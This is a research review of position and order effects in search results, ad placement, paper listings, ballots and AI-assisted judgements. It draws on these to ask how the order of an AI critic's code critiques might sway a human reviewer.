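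In astrophysics, only 147 papers came first by accident, too few to show a reliable difference in citations from papers in fifth place. Haque and Ginsparg got a firmer result by combining the first three places, where papers whose authors hadn't rushed to submit had a median of 12 citations, compared with 9 for papers in places 10 to 40. However, a paper could come first by accident mainly on days when few authors rushed, and those days may also have had fewer papers competing for attention.

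The archive also had a page that listed each day's papers in reverse. In mathematics and computer science, most people who read the listings on the website used that page. *Last but not Least* (2010), a follow-up to the first study, found that papers near the end of the announcements also gained readers and citations. The last paper announced comes first on the reversed page, so this fits the idea that readers favour what they see at the top of their screen.

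A single day near the top could affect a paper's citations years later. Haque and Ginsparg suggest that extra readers lead to a few early citations, which then lead others to the paper. Keane and colleagues warn of a similar loop in search engines that learn from clicks, where a page at the top gets more clicks and those clicks then help keep it there.

### A click is not a considered choice

Clicking takes little effort and is easy to undo, while booking a hotel or ordering a product takes more thought. Ursu found that when hotels were listed in random order, position affected whether customers clicked on a hotel, but not how likely they were to book it once they had clicked. Higher hotels still got more bookings overall because more people opened their pages.

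When Expedia used its normal ranking, higher hotels did get more bookings per click. The results from the random order suggest that this happened because Expedia put hotels people wanted near the top, not because a high rank persuades people to buy.

Advertisers care about this difference because they pay for each click. In *Location, Location, Location*, Agarwal, Hosanagar and Smith (2011) randomly varied how much an online pet-food retailer bid for Google ads on 68 search terms over 45 days, which moved its ads up and down the page. They measured clicks and the conversion rate, the share of clicks that led to an order.

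In the researchers' model, each position an ad moved down cut the odds of a click by about a third on average and raised the odds that a click led to an order by about half. For more specific search terms, revenue was higher in lower positions. Lower positions also cost less, so they were more profitable for almost every term.

One possible explanation is that casual browsers click the first ad and leave, while serious buyers continue down the page and compare several shops. Agarwal and colleagues also suggest that buyers favour the last shop they visit. Their data contain only daily totals for each search term, so they can't follow individual customers to test either explanation.

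The increase in conversion is less certain than the fall in clicks. At about 0.02 orders per search term per day, the retailer received only 50 to 80 orders in the whole experiment. Agarwal and colleagues found the same pattern in records from a clothing retailer, but there the positions weren't assigned at random. Ghose and Yang had earlier found that conversion falls further down the page, using data that went as far as position 131. Agarwal and colleagues studied only the first seven positions, and when they looked at a wider range for the clothing retailer, the upward trend disappeared.

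Some clicks at the top are mistakes. Simonov and Hill (2018), in *Competitive Advertising on Brand Search*, studied what happens when someone searches Bing for a brand and sees a competitor's ad. They used data on 1,459 brands from a small share of searches in which Bing had randomised the ads for its own purposes. Competitors took 1–3% of the searches when the brand's own ad was at the top, and 6–20% when one to four competitors' ads were in the top places instead.

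Many of those extra clicks were worth little. After clicking a competitor's ad at the top, 42.6% of people returned to Bing within 30 seconds, compared with about 6% of those who clicked the brand's own link. Simonov and Hill attribute 14.8 percentage points of the 42.6% to the fact that people who click on competitors are more likely to leave any site quickly. The remaining 27.8 points are extra returns caused by the competitor's ad being there. That fits with people clicking the top link because they assumed it was the brand's, although some may have wanted a quick look at an alternative.

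Position also mattered much more for a competitor's link than for the brand's own. Simonov and Hill estimate that a competitor's link was 24% as likely to be clicked in second place as in first, while the brand's own link was 54% as likely to be clicked in fifth place as in first. People looking for a particular brand will search further down the list for it, but they click on a competitor mostly when it is at the top. Bing had not designed the randomisation as an experiment, so the researchers had to reconstruct a comparison group from ordinary searches.

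Opening a critique is similar to clicking on a hotel, and accepting the critique after checking the code is more like booking the hotel. If reviewers behave like Expedia's customers, the order will affect which critiques they check but not what they decide about those they have checked. A reviewer who accepts the first critique without checking it is closer to someone who clicks the wrong ad on Bing. But the Bing user sees the wrong website within seconds, while the reviewer may never discover the mistake.

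### Which effects are large?

The largest effects are in web search, where moving a result down one or two places can reduce its clicks by around half. The effects for NBER papers are modest, even though the list is longer. One likely reason is that people usually stop searching once they find a good result, so a click on one result means fewer clicks on the others. A subscriber can open as many papers as they like, and a reviewer who has to deal with every critique is more like the subscriber in this respect.

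The figures in the table have different baselines, so they can't be ranked precisely. For example, one is a 53% gain over the average of six places, and another is a 44% loss after moving down one place.

| Setting | What varied | Effect | Size |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google, Mendler-Dünner and colleagues | Swapped results 1 and 2 | First result's click rate fell from 43% to 24% | Large |
| Google, Mendler-Dünner and colleagues | Swapped results 1 and 3 | First result's click rate fell by 27 points | Large |
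| Simulated Google, Keane and colleagues | Reversed ten results | Best result's share of first clicks fell from 70% to 10% | Very large, for a move of nine places |
| Expedia hotels, Ursu | Random order | Places 1–5 gained 6.2 points in clicks over places 21 and below; bookings per click didn't change | Large for clicks, none for bookings per click |
| Recommended articles, *A Study of Position Bias in Digital Library Recommender Systems* | Shuffled sets of six | Top article got 53% or 87% more clicks than average | Large in relative terms, under one point in absolute terms |
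| NBER papers, Feenberg and colleagues | Effectively random order | First paper got 33% more views and 27% more citations | Modest |
| arXiv papers, Haque and Ginsparg | Accidental first place | 44–53% more downloads and 38–71% more citations | Moderate, but only a few citations per paper |
| Pet-food ads, Agarwal and colleagues | Random bids | Lower ads got fewer clicks but more orders per click | Large for clicks, reversed for orders per click |
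| Brand searches on Bing, Simonov and Hill | Random ad order | Competitors took 6–20% of searches from the top, and 1–3% from below the brand's ad | Large, but 42.6% of people who clicked a competitor at the top soon returned |

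## Do people pass over lower items because they miss them or because they trust the ranking?

Both seem to happen. People often pick a result near the top without looking at the ones below it, and eye tracking gives plenty of evidence for this. They also seem to read a better result lower down and still choose the higher one. There is less evidence for this, and much of it comes from experiments with a few dozen students.

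Click logs don't record what people looked at or why they clicked. Researchers have therefore proposed several click models that give different explanations for why lower items get fewer clicks, but very different explanations can predict the same clicks.

### Three models of the same clicks

The examination model is the simplest click model, and it blames a lack of looking. Ramirez Milian and Oosterhuis (2026), in *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model*, write it like this:

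P(click) = θₖ × a

Here k is the item's rank, θₖ is the chance that a person examines an item at that rank, and a is the item's appeal, meaning the chance that a person who examines it clicks it.

The θₖ values describe an average user, so they can be wrong for a particular user. Niu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Personalized Bias for Unbiased Learning to Rank*, give the example of a person who examines the second result half the time when the average is 40%. If only that person makes a certain search, using the average will make the second result look more appealing than it is.

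The cascade model also blames a lack of looking, but explains it by what people have already found. They read from the top, decide about each item in turn and stop at the first one they click. Chapelle and Zhang (2009), in *A Dynamic Bayesian Network Click Model for Web Search Ranking*, give the formula:

P(click at rank i) = rᵢ × (1 − r₁) × (1 − r₂) × … × (1 − rᵢ₋₁)

Here rᵢ is the appeal of the item at rank i. Each bracket is the chance that the person passed over one of the items above rank i, so their product is the chance that the person reaches rank i. In this model, an item can lose clicks just because a good item is above it.

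In the trust-bias model, rank still matters after a person has looked. *When Inverse Propensity Scoring does not Work* (2020) describes this model, which we can write like this:

P(click) = θₖ × [R × gₖ + (1 − R) × bₖ]

R is the probability that the item is relevant. A person who examines an item at rank k clicks on it with probability gₖ if it is relevant and bₖ if it is not. If people trust the ranker, one or both of these probabilities are higher near the top. If gₖ is always 1 and bₖ is always 0, the model reduces to the examination model.

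Suppose a list has three items, each with an appeal of 0.5. In the cascade model, everyone looks at the first item and half of them click it. The other half go on to the second item and half of those click it, so a quarter of people look at the third. The examination model predicts the same clicks if we set θₖ to 1, 0.5 and 0.25.

The trust-bias model can produce these clicks even if everyone looks at all three items. Let R be 0.5 for each item. At rank 1, people click on 90% of relevant items and 10% of irrelevant ones, so the click rate is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5. At rank 2, lower trust halves both percentages to 45% and 5%. At rank 3, it halves them again.

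| Rank | Chance of looking, examination and cascade models | Chance of looking, trust-bias model | Chance of a click after looking, trust-bias model | Chance of a click, all three models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.125 | 0.125 |

Changing the top item can show whether clicks follow the cascade model. If the top item's appeal rises to 0.9, the cascade model predicts that only 10% of people reach the second item and 5% click it. If the top item's appeal falls to 0.1, 90% reach the second item and 45% click it. The other two models predict that 25% click the second item in both cases, because in those models the appeal of the item above has no effect.

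Moving items around helps much less in telling whether people missed an item or distrusted it. In the example, a relevant item gets 90% of possible clicks at rank 1 and 45% at rank 2, while an irrelevant one gets 10% and 5%. We would see the same numbers if trust had no effect and half of the people never looked at rank 2. Clicks depend on the chance of looking at an item multiplied by the chance of clicking after looking, so halving either one gives the same result.

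Swapping items between positions can hint at trust if trust affects good and bad items differently. *Reaching the End of Unbiasedness* (2022) rewrites the trust-bias model as a linear function of relevance, with one part that grows with relevance and another that adds clicks regardless of relevance. An examination model has only the first part, so it predicts that relevant and irrelevant items lose the same share of their clicks when they make the same move down. If irrelevant items lose a much larger share, people not looking can't be the whole explanation.

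According to *Learning from User Interactions with Rankings* (2020), a model with trust bias fitted clicks from people's searches of their emails and cloud files better than a model with only position bias. This is some evidence that people trust the ranking. But the model with trust bias may fit better because it is more flexible, and a better fit to clicks doesn't show which items people saw.

### What click experiments found

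Craswell, Taylor and colleagues (2008), in *An experimental comparison of click position-bias models*, changed the order of results on a major search engine and tested four explanations of the clicks that followed:

- People consider every result on its merits, so position has no effect.
- Some people click on the top result whatever it is.
- Attention fades with rank, as in the examination model.
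- People read downwards and leave once they find something worthwhile, as in the cascade model.

The cascade model best explained the early ranks. A simple fading of attention fitted badly. The idea that some people click blindly on the top result also fitted badly, which counts against the crudest kind of trust in the ranking. The experiment couldn't rule out that people read lower results and mark them down for their rank, because none of the four explanations it tested included that behavior.

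The cascade model was less accurate for results further down the list. *Papers from WSDM 2008 on click position bias and social bookmark data* (2007), a blog post about the paper, reports that the explanation with no position effect was the most accurate for those results. Craswell and colleagues suggest that people first look for something good enough near the top and, if they find nothing, scan all the results before clicking. This fits the eye-tracking finding that results below the edge of the screen get roughly equal attention.

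Chapelle and Zhang tested several models on 58 million searches in the UK. They set aside every search in which a given page came first, fitted each model to the searches in which the page was lower, and predicted how often people would click the page in first place. The cascade model's predictions were more accurate than the examination model's. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the cascade model can handle only searches with exactly one click, and the researchers dropped the rest when they tested it.

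One of their examples shows how much the item above can matter. When people in the UK searched for "myspace" and the site's main address came first, 97% clicked on it. When it came second, below the UK version of the site, only 11% did. A model with separate terms for position and appeal predicted a click rate of 21% in first place, because the low rate in second place reduced its estimate of the site's appeal. Trust that depends only on rank seems unlikely to explain such a big drop, since moving from first place to second usually only halves the click rate. But we can't tell whether the people who chose the UK site had noticed the main one below it.

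Chapelle and Zhang also proposed a more realistic version of the cascade, in which people who click a result stop if it satisfies them and may continue if it doesn't. Anyone who isn't satisfied examines the next result with a fixed chance, and a chance of 0.9 gave the best predictions. Suppose every item has an appeal of 0.5 and satisfies half of those who click it. The chance of going on from one item to the next is then 0.9 × (1 − 0.5 × 0.5), or about 0.68, so about 46% of people reach the third item, compared with 25% in the simple cascade.

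Glick, Richards and colleagues (2014), in *How Does Ranking Affect User Choice in Online Search?*, used Bing's logs, without eye tracking, to look for signs that people trust the ranking. They reasoned that a search engine's endorsement matters less for a well-known website than for an obscure one, so if people follow rank because they trust Bing, a high position should help well-known sites less. If a high position works mainly by making people notice a site, it should help well-known sites more, because people who notice them are more likely to click.

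The researchers applied this test to four searches: "Sports", "Phone Numbers", "Fun Games" and "Free Movies". When they measured a site's reputation by its average rank, reputation mattered less in the top two places for two of the searches, which points to trust. The other two showed no clear difference. With a different measure of reputation, the results for one search pointed to trust and those for another pointed to people missing lower results. When the researchers included both measures in the same analysis, they found no clear pattern. Glick and colleagues lean towards trust as the stronger influence but call the evidence suggestive rather than conclusive, which seems right given four searches and such unstable estimates. Microsoft, which owns Bing, helped to fund the work.

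### Choosing between two results in plain view

Eye tracking allows a better test because researchers can focus on results that people nearly always see. In *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback*, Joachims, Granka and colleagues (2005) tried to explain why students looked at Google's top two results about equally often but clicked the first much more. The first result may usually have been better, or the students may have trusted Google to put the better one first.

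The researchers recruited 22 more students and obtained usable eye recordings from 16. Six saw Google's normal order, five saw the top two results swapped, and five saw the whole page reversed. When asked afterwards, none of the students reported suspecting anything. Separate judges compared the abstracts (the title, extract and address shown for each result) without knowing their original order.

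The table covers pages on which a student clicked exactly one of the top two results:

| Order shown | Abstract the judges preferred | Clicks on the top result | Clicks on the second result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Normal | Top | 19 | 1 |
| Normal | Second | 5 | 2 |
| Normal | No difference | 9 | 1 |
| Swapped | Top | 15 | 1 |
| Swapped | Second | 10 | 7 |
| Swapped | No difference | 11 | 3 |

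If students chose on merit alone, the better abstract should have done equally well in either position. In the normal order, it got 19 of 20 clicks when it was first but only 2 of 7 when it was second. This could have happened even if students chose on merit alone, provided Google's top result was usually much better when it was better and only slightly worse when it was worse. The swapped pages help to check this because they put the result Google had ranked first in second place. Students still clicked the top result more often, even when the second had the better abstract.

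Joachims and colleagues conclude that the students had substantial trust in Google, which is the source of the term "trust bias". However, their count may include pages where the student never looked at the second result. In their earlier recordings, students who clicked the first result had looked at the second beforehand only 57% of the time.

We can roughly correct for students who never looked at the second result. Across both groups, the second result had the better abstract in 24 of these cases, and students chose the worse top result in 15 of them. If 57% of those 15 had looked at the second result, then among students who saw both, about eight or nine clicked the worse result and nine clicked the better one. The same correction for pages with a better top result leaves about 19 clicks on the top result and two on the second. By this estimate, students who saw both chose the better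 result about 90% of the time when it was on top and about half the time when it was second.

That still looks like trust, but part of the original gap probably came from students not looking at the second result. The correction also assumes that students looked at the second result equally often on every kind of page. All of these clicks came from 11 people, so a few who habitually clicked the first result could have had a large effect.

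Even so, the students also used their own judgment. When a student skipped one result and clicked another below it, the judges preferred the clicked result about 80% of the time on the swapped pages and 83% on the reversed ones, which is about as often as the judges agreed with each other.

*In Google we trust* (Pan, Hembrooke and colleagues, 2007) reports that students strongly favoured higher links even when their abstracts were less relevant. This is almost certainly the same experiment as in the 2005 paper, since it has the same three arrangements and ten tasks, and five of its six authors also wrote the earlier paper. The sample is therefore probably the same 16 students, and the two papers shouldn't count as separate evidence.

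More support comes from *An eye tracking study of the effect of target rank* (2007), which tested how well people searched when the result they needed was further down the page. They did worse, partly because they rarely looked that far. Their performance dropped most when they were looking for information rather than a particular site, and in those tasks they tried the top results even when these seemed less relevant. A site's homepage is easy to recognise from its name and address, but when people can't tell from the summary in the search results whether a page has the answer, they have more reason to rely on its rank.

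### The German follow-up

Schultheiß, Sünkler and Lewandowski, in *We still trust in Google, but less than 10 years ago*, repeated the experiment in April 2016 with 25 students in Germany. Each student had ten tasks and saw pages in the normal, swapped or reversed order throughout. The table shows how often their first click went to the result that Google had originally ranked first:

| Order shown | First clicks on Google's favourite | Average time on the results page |
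| --- | --- | --- |
| Normal | About 80% | 16.5 seconds |
| Top two swapped | About 55% | 23.4 seconds |
| All ten reversed | About 50% | 37.6 seconds |

When the result Google ranked first was moved to second place, its share of first clicks fell by about 25 percentage points, although the students looked at the top two results almost equally often. Even in tenth place, it still got about half of the first clicks. In the statistical analysis, position influenced what the students looked at more than relevance did, but relevance had much more influence on what they clicked.

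This suggests that the German students mostly judged results for themselves once they had seen them. We can't attribute that to ten years of growing scepticism, because most of them studied library and information subjects, and the researchers suspect that courses on web searching had made them better at searching. The students also didn't write their own queries, and an experimenter was present.

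The students also had to rate all ten abstracts for relevance after each task, and anyone who expected this could have read the next page more carefully than they would at home. Schultheiß and colleagues see an advantage in having participants rate the results themselves, since people can differ about what is relevant. But the students gave these ratings after clicking, and they may have rated a result more highly because they had chosen it, which would exaggerate the influence of relevance on clicks.

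### Is it a mistake to trust the ranking?

*Trustworthiness Evaluations of Search Results* (2023) distinguishes between people who click high results to save effort and people who click them because they trust the search engine to rank good results highly. Both can be reasonable if the ranker is usually right, because reading takes time and an item's rank, like its title, is evidence about the item.

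Ma (2026), in *Bayesian Rational Search Engine User*, models this mathematically. A person can inspect items one at a time. The person's payoff is the relevance of the best item found, or of some alternative outside the list, minus a fixed amount for each item inspected. Ma shows that the person can do no better than to start at the top and work down, so they only have to decide when to stop.

The answer depends on how reliable the ranker is, which Ma measures like this:

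ρ = σₓ² / (σₓ² + σₑ²)

Here σₓ² is the variance in the items' true relevance, and σₑ² is the variance of the random error in the ranker's scores. The order is nearly perfect when ρ is close to 1 and nearly random when it is close to 0.

The person should stop once this condition holds:

M − m ≥ α + κ

M is the relevance of the best option so far, and m is the person's current estimate of the page's average quality. The term α is how much better or worse than average the next item is expected to be, given its rank. The last term, κ, is an extra margin for the chance that the next item is unexpectedly good or reveals something useful about the rest. So people stop when their best option is sufficiently better than what they expect to find next.

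A person may stop after one item for any of three reasons. They may trust the ranker so much that they wouldn't look at a second item whatever the first was like. The first item may be so good that they commit to it, or so bad that they decide the whole page is poor and give up. A log that records only how far people read can't show which reason applied.

When ρ falls, rank should matter less. If it drops from 0.81 to 0.25, for example, the expected lead of the first item over the second shrinks by 44%. The variation that rank doesn't predict also roughly doubles, so a lower item is more likely to be much better than expected from its rank. A rational person who knows the ranker is this unreliable has more reason to keep reading down the list.

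But the students in the reversed groups didn't know the order had been reversed. Ma assumes that people know how reliable the ranker is and learn only about the quality of the page. Someone who believes the order is good will infer from a very poor first result that everything below it is even worse, and may leave. In Ma's model, people are most likely to keep reading after a mediocre item, whereas in the usual cascade models a better item can only make them more likely to stop.

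Pan and colleagues found that students examined the degraded pages more closely but still succeeded less often. Rational readers would also look more closely, whether they noticed that something was wrong with the order or just kept finding mediocre results. Joachims and colleagues also found that clicks per query fell from 0.80 to 0.64 on reversed pages, as we would expect if some people gave up.

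The lower success rate on bad pages also doesn't show that people trusted the ranking more than they should have. If the best result is in tenth place, finding it takes more work, and a sensible person with limited time will sometimes stop too soon.

Choosing a worse result after seeing a better one is harder to explain. In Ma's model, inspecting an item reveals exactly how relevant it is, and people then choose the best item they have found. Rank doesn't affect that choice, so the model has no trust bias after inspection. But an abstract only hints at what is on the page. To keep the model manageable, Ma leaves out the stage where people judge a page by its abstract, and trust in the ranking may affect that judgment.

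Suppose Google puts the better of two pages first 80% of the time, and a student who reads both abstracts picks the better page 70% of the time. Their mistakes are independent. The student now thinks that the second result looks better. There are two possibilities:

- Google is right and the student is wrong, which has a chance of 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24.
- Google is wrong and the student is right, which has a chance of 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14.

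The first result is therefore still the better page in 63% of such cases (0.24/0.38), so the student should click on it despite preferring the other abstract. If somebody secretly swaps the results, the order shown is right only 20% of the time, and the same choice is correct in about 10% of these cases. The student is reasoning the same way, but from a false belief about the ranking.

Whether the real students trusted Google too much depends on how good its order was. Across the normal and swapped groups, the judges preferred one of the top two abstracts on 120 pages, and on 72 of those (60%) they preferred the one Google had originally ranked first. If the example used 60% instead of 80%, the first result would be the better page in only 39% of the disputed cases, so the student should click on the second.

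This suggests that the students trusted Google's order more than they should have. But the judges compared abstracts, and Google's ranking may have reflected qualities of the pages that the abstracts didn't show. If the top page was better much more often than the top abstract was, the students' trust could have been justified.

Ma also tested the model on search logs from the Chinese search engine Baidu. A ranker trained on how far people read agreed more closely with expert judgements than comparable rankers trained on clicks. So the model captures something useful about behaviour, but people could produce the same pattern by following a simple habit.

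A good ranker's mistakes can also go undetected. Ma proves that once a ranker is reliable enough, a rational user always stops at the first item, even though a lower one is sometimes better. Nobody then looks at the lower items, so the errors don't show up in the logs.

The wrong order was easier to notice on the reversed pages because it was wrong in the same way every time. A student who found the right answer at the bottom of the first few pages could learn to check there. The German students looked more at the top and bottom of the reversed pages than at the middle, which may be a sign of such learning. Students would have no such pattern to learn from a ranking that is usually right and occasionally wrong.

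## Does meeting something first change how it is judged?

Seeing something first can change how people judge it, even when they read everything and the order carries no information. But the effects are often modest, and under some conditions people give more weight to what they saw last. So a reviewer who reads all five of an AI critic's critiques may still judge them differently in a different order, though it is harder to predict which critiques would be judged more favorably.

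### How early items get extra weight

One way order can affect judgment is through memory. People who hear a list of words and then try to recall them do best with the first few and the last few, and worst with the middle. Psychologists call this the serial-position effect. They usually explain the advantage of the early words by the extra time people have to rehearse them. That advantage shrinks when the list is long or the words come quickly. The last words are still in short-term memory when the test begins, and 15 to 30 seconds of another task, such as arithmetic, can erase their advantage.

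Critiques stay on the screen, so memory should matter less than in a recall test. But a reviewer who reads the list, spends 20 minutes looking at the code and then decides from memory is a bit like someone in a recall test who does arithmetic between seeing the list and recalling it. The first critiques may still have an advantage by then, but the last ones have probably lost theirs.

Early items can also affect how people judge later ones. In 1946 the psychologist Solomon Asch gave people a list of a person's traits, starting with either the good ones or the bad ones. The words were the same, but people thought better of the person when the good traits came first. Perhaps the early words changed the meaning of the later ones, so that "critical" suggested a sharp mind after "intelligent" and spite after "envious". People may also have discounted words that didn't fit their first impression,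 or paid less attention as the list went on, which is hard to distinguish from not reading the later items at all.

Anchoring is a pull towards a figure or verdict that people have already seen. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI advice in pathology (the diagnosis of disease from tissue samples), reports that professionals who made an estimate alone and then again with an AI's help shifted towards the AI's output. This is only weak evidence about order, because the professionals saw the AI's output after making their own estimates, and because it is sensible to move towards an AI that is usually right.

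### When the last item counts for more

In 1925 Frederick Hansen Lund gave students a document supporting one side of a controversy and then another supporting the opposite side. Whichever they read first had more influence. Psychologists generally accepted this until 1950, when Cromwell found that later arguments persuaded people more, a recency effect. Later experiments have found both effects.

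Hogarth and Einhorn proposed in 1992 that the effect of order depends on when people update their opinion. In a simplified version, a reviewer rates a code change from 0 to 10 and starts at 5. One comment suggests that the change is worthless (0) and another that it is excellent (10).

- If the reviewer updates after each comment and moves halfway towards it, the bad comment followed by the good one gives 5 → 2.5 → 6.25. The opposite order gives 5 → 7.5 → 3.75. The last comment wins.
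- If the reviewer waits until the end, they may take the first comment as a starting point and adjust for the other. Suppose they move 40% of the way. They finish at 4 if the bad comment came first and at 6 if the good one did, so the first comment wins.

An experiment on judging athletes partly supports this. Smith, Greenlees and Manley (2009) showed people clips of an ultimate frisbee player whose skill either rose or fell from clip to clip. People who left some or all of their ratings until the end gave more weight to the first clips. Giving every rating after each clip removed this primacy effect but didn't produce a recency effect.

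The effect of order also depends on the audience. Lana (1961) found that the first argument had more influence on people who already knew the topic well, and the last argument on people who didn't. Haugtvedt and Petty (1992) found that people who enjoy thinking hard stuck with an initial message when they heard a weak reply, while others changed their minds. But a later experiment by Petty and colleagues found the opposite pattern when the arguments didn't come in distinct chunks, so the 1992 result is not a dependable rule.

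Expert reviewers know their subject and presumably think hard, which should favour the first critique. They may also accept or reject each critique as they go, which should weaken or reverse that advantage. They decide whether to approve the whole change at the end, so if Hogarth and Einhorn are right, the order of the critiques may matter more for that decision than for the decisions on individual critiques. Nobody seems to have tested this on code reviewers.

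### Names on a ballot

Elections provide the largest real-world test, because some places randomise the order of the candidates. Before each election, California draws the letters of the alphabet by lot and lists candidates in that order. *Alphabet Soup* (Freeder, de Benedictis-Kessner and Bernhard, 2025) used this to study 29,076 local elections between 1995 and 2021.

Candidates listed first received 33% of the vote on average and the others 22.9%, but most of that gap comes from differences in the number of candidates per race. Half of the candidates in a two-person race are listed first, compared with a tenth in a ten-person race, so first-listed candidates come disproportionately from small races, where the average share is larger. Once the researchers allowed for the number of candidates, the advantage fell from about ten percentage points to between 1.3 and 1.5.

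The advantage also depends on what else voters know. *Estimating Causal Effects of Ballot Order from a Randomized Natural Experiment* (Ho and Imai, 2008) studied 473 candidates in California's statewide races. The blog post *A Bayesian take on ballot order effects* (2018) quotes results from Darren Grant's study of primaries and runoffs in Texas, where counties also randomise the order.

| Election | Advantage of being listed first |
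| --- | --- |
| California local races, 1995–2021 | 1.3–1.5 points of vote share, and a 4.7–5.8 point higher chance of winning |
| California general elections, major parties, 1978–2002 | None detectable |
| California primaries, major parties, 1978–2002 | About 1–3 points |
| California statewide races without party labels, 1978–2002 | About 2–3 points |
| Texas primaries and runoffs, low-profile offices, 2014 | Nearly 10 points |

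The Texas figure compares first place with last, while Freeder and colleagues compare first place with all the others, so the two don't measure the same thing. Still, order fairly consistently matters most when voters have little other information. Freeder and colleagues found the largest effects for offices such as treasurer, clerk and school board member, and a smaller, statistically insignificant one for mayor. Party labels also reduce the effect, but may not eliminate it. In New Hampshire in 2016, Donald Trump gained an estimated 1.7 points from being listed first, and Hillary Clinton gained 1.5.

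These effects are small compared with those on search clicks, but they can still decide close contests. Ho and Imai estimate that ballot order might have changed the winner in as many as 12% of the primary races they examined.

However, voters don't necessarily read every name. Ho and Imai attribute the effect to the effort of considering each extra candidate, which leads some voters to settle on an early one and stop. The advantage therefore partly reflects which names voters read, so we can't treat all of it as a primacy effect.

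Voters also have to choose one candidate over the others, while a reviewer can accept every critique or none. Ballot propositions are a closer match because voters answer yes or no to each. Researchers found no order effect for propositions in Texas or California. That is encouraging for reviewers who judge critiques one at a time, although voters have often heard about a proposition beforehand and a reviewer sees each critique for the first time.

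### An AI summary before or after the evidence

In their 2026 experiment on product reviews, Wang and colleagues showed each source of information separately, which makes it a better test than a page people can skim. Participants imagined buying four products for a friend: a camera, a dog leash, a changing table and garbage bags. They rated each product after reading its description, again after seeing either an AI summary or four user reviews, and a third time after seeing the other source. The researchers edited real Amazon summaries so that the positive and negative versions covered the same points.

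Participants rated their attitude to the product and how likely they were to buy it, each on a five-point scale. The researchers measured how far each source moved a rating in the direction it favoured. When the AI summary came first, the movement was 0.250 points larger for attitude and 0.221 points larger for purchase intent.

Those two figures are averages over the summary and the reviews. In a separate analysis of the summary alone, the differences were 0.503 and 0.442, almost exactly twice as large, so the differences for the reviews must have been about zero. Nearly all of the order effect therefore came from the AI summary, and the reviews were about equally influential in either position. An exploratory comparison by the researchers shows the same thing.

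Bad news from the AI mattered most. We can use the model's coefficients to work out how far a summary moved the attitude of someone whose previous rating was average:

| AI summary | Shown before the reviews | Shown after the reviews |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Negative | 1.48 points | 0.62 points |
| Positive | 0.30 points | 0.16 points |

Because critiques contain only negative points, a reviewer who reads the critic's list before the code could form a worse opinion of the code than one who reads the code first.

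But the experiment doesn't prove that people gave the summary too much weight when it came first. People learn less from a summary after reading several reviews, so it is reasonable for it to change their ratings less. The coefficients also measure how ratings changed as each source appeared, and don't directly compare the final ratings. When the two sources disagreed, people's ratings moved more towards the reviews.

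People were also bad at judging what had influenced them. They ranked the AI summary as more helpful than the reviews in only 15.6% of cases, but it had moved their ratings more than the reviews did in about 27–28%. Asking reviewers whether the first critique swayed them may therefore miss some of its influence.

A larger study found a weaker effect of placement. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) showed 2,004 people mock search pages about four debated health topics. Some pages had no AI summary, and others had one at the top or in the middle that stressed either benefits or harms. The researchers registered their main hypotheses in advance.

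Including a summary shifted attitudes towards the view it presented by about a quarter of a standard deviation. Putting it at the top instead of the middle added about 0.10 standard deviations for summaries about benefits and 0.17 for those about harms. Only the difference for harms was statistically significant on its own. Placement had no significant effect on what people intended to do or which policies they supported. People could scroll past a summary in the middle of the page, so the small effect on attitudes may have come from some of them not reading it.

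### Seeing the AI's answer before forming one's own

Doctors also seem to defer more to an AI when they see its answer first. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, a report from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department (DBMI), attributes this result to *Divergent impacts of explainable AI for dermatological diagnosis on clinicians versus lay people*, a study published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026. Zewe's MIT News article, *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, covers the same study, so the two accounts are not separate evidence.

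An earlier version of the study, *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), reports that 153 primary care physicians diagnosed skin conditions from 12 images each, with an AI that was right about 79% of the time. Some physicians made a diagnosis, saw the AI's suggestion and then answered again. Others saw the suggestion before their first answer and then reconsidered with it hidden. Another 623 people without medical training judged whether moles were cancerous under the same two arrangements.

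The researchers called participants deferential if they were right only on images the AI got right. Among physicians who read explanations written by a language model, the share of deferential participants was 19 percentage points higher when the AI went first. Among the public, it was 8.4 points higher on average, but the difference was not statistically significant.

The figure for physicians is uncertain because the groups were small. Each of the study's eight groups had about 19 physicians, so 19 percentage points is only three or four people. The definition of deference is also a problem. Without AI, the physicians' first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time, and the AI was usually wrong on two or three of a physician's images. If those images were as hard as the rest, a physician working without AI would have a 78% chance of missing all of them if there were two (0.885²) and 69%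 if there were three (0.885³). Many physicians would therefore be labelled deferential even if they had ignored the AI. This affects both arrangements, so the comparison between them is still fair, but the label doesn't show that a particular physician gave in to the AI.

By the end, both groups had seen the same information, and their overall accuracy did not differ significantly. This is consistent with greater deference, because following an AI that is right four times out of five helps on most images and hurts on the others. The abstract reports that when the AI was wrong, outcomes were worse if it came first. The overall estimate for physicians is also too imprecise to rule out a difference of several points.

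These experiments varied whether people saw the AI's answer before or after making their own judgement, but not the order of several AI suggestions. They are therefore most directly relevant to whether a reviewer should read the code before opening the critic's list, and less relevant to which critique should come first.

### When the AI's first answers are wrong

A first critique can shape the reviewer's opinion of the critic as well as of the code. *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust* (2020) cites a 2015 experiment by Dietvorst and colleagues in which people tended to avoid an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake. But few researchers had studied whether the timing of the mistake matters.

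A survey, *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024), describes an experiment in which people who saw an AI's strengths early made significantly more errors, because a good first impression made them too ready to follow it. People who saw its weaknesses early relied more on themselves and made fewer errors, but they underestimated the AI. *To Err Is AI!* (2024) raises a similar concern about a debugging exercise meant to help people decide when to rely on an AI. The results didn't support the original hypotheses, and the paper warns that showing people a system's weaknesses may anchor them and make them rely on it too little.

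Some loss of trust after an early mistake is reasonable. Suppose a new critic is equally likely to be good, with 80% of its critiques valid, or poor, with 20% valid. Its first critique then has a 50% chance of being valid. If that critique turns out to be false, the chance that the critic is good falls to 20%, and the chance that its next critique is valid falls to 32% (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2). If the next one is valid, both chances return to 50%.

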